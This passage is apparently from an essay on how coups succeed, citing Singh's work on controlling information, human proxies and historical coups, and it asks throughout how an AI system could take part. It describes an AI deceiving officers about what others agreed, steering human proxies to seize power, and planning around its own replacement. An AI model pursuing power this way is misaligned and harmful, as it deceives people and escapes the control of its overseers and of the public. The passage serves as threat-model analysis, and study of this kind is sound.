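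A better persuader might not raise the share of coups that succeed. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk, so the success rate reflects how much risk they accept. Plotters with an excellent AI adviser might reach acceptable odds sooner and attempt more coups, with about the same proportion succeeding. Capozza also argues that success depends on arms, command and closeness to power, and that extra people add nothing. If so, talking to thousands of people at once would help less than winning over the commander of the palace guard.

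### Making the others believe it

Singh advises plotters to seize the broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won, rather than explain why they deserve to win. He calls this bluff "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. It can also work against plotters. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. By Singh's account, Yeltsin's side convinced people that many soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters then doubted that their own troops would obey and called off an attack on parliament.

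Charisma does not make up for an unclear message. Hugo Chávez, a gifted speaker who was later elected president of Venezuela, led a failed coup there in 1992. According to Singh, as reported in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the coup had widespread support but failed because its leaders' message was garbled.

A message's credibility also depends on who delivers it. When Turkish plotters seized a television station in July 2016, a newsreader read out their anonymous statement. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh says the statement lacked credibility. People believe a general who shows his face because he probably wouldn't take that risk unless he expected to win. An AI system can't give the same assurance, since nobody can shoot it if the coup fails, so it would need a general willing to take the risk for it.

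Leaders have defeated coups without appearing in person. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television in uniform to oppose a coup. Quarterly Review's *Overthrowing your leader* describes how Hitler, after officers tried to kill him and seize Berlin in July 1944, telephoned the commander of the city's guard battalion to show that he was alive. In 2016 the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, addressed the country by telephone on a channel the plotters hadn't yet shut down. A voice or a picture was enough because each man already had authority. Today a forger could imitate them, but officers who know about forgeries might also doubt a genuine call.

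Orbach thinks Singh underrates such standing and the beliefs behind it. Rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936, and some undecided commanders had begun to lean towards them. The emperor then ordered the army to put the revolt down. Many Japanese considered him divine, so nobody important could support the rebels after that. Orbach also points out that Singh's sample starts in 1950 and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

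Controlling the message can also fail for practical reasons. Henri Barkey told the Carnegie Endowment (2017) that the Turkish plotters had too few soldiers on the streets, chose odd targets and didn't seem to coordinate their units, so perhaps no announcement could have saved them. The Strategy Bridge describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that nearly succeeded through control of information, until loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters.

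An AI system could talk privately with all forty of a general's officers at once, but each officer has to believe that the others will act, and he can't see what they were told. Singh makes this point about Twitter, which he says spreads information privately, whereas a television broadcast reaches everyone at once and everyone knows that it has. An AI adviser could tell each officer that the others have agreed, but the officers would have to trust it, and two who compared what they had been told could expose a lie.

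### Working through human proxies

Political sponsors often lose control of the people they put forward. Sieyès wanted Bonaparte to provide the military force for his coup, but within weeks Bonaparte had pushed him aside and taken the top post. Papen became Hitler's vice-chancellor and expected to restrain him. Within eighteen months, Hitler's men had killed two of Papen's aides and Papen had lost the post. An AI system might keep more control over a human proxy by giving advice the proxy couldn't do without. But a proxy who commands soldiers can get advice elsewhere, including from another AI system.

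Using several proxies can raise both the chance that one takes power and the chance that the scheme is exposed. If each of 20 proxies has an independent 5% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance of exposure is the same if each also has an independent 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme. However, the proxies' chances of success wouldn't be independent, because they might be competing for the same office or need the same crisis.

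Proxies can be civilians as well as soldiers. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* examines 242 successful military coups since 1950, of which 189 apparently had civilian support or involvement. In a foiled plot in Benin, the alleged organisers included a sports minister and a businessman said to have funded it. Because the data leave out failed coups, they can't show whether civilian help makes success more likely. Still, they suggest that a persuader who couldn't reach the officers might start with their friends, funders or political allies.

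Even with willing proxies, an AI system can't count on being able to wait for years, as Lenin did. Companies often replace a model after a year or two, and its successor might have different plans or no information about who the proxies were.
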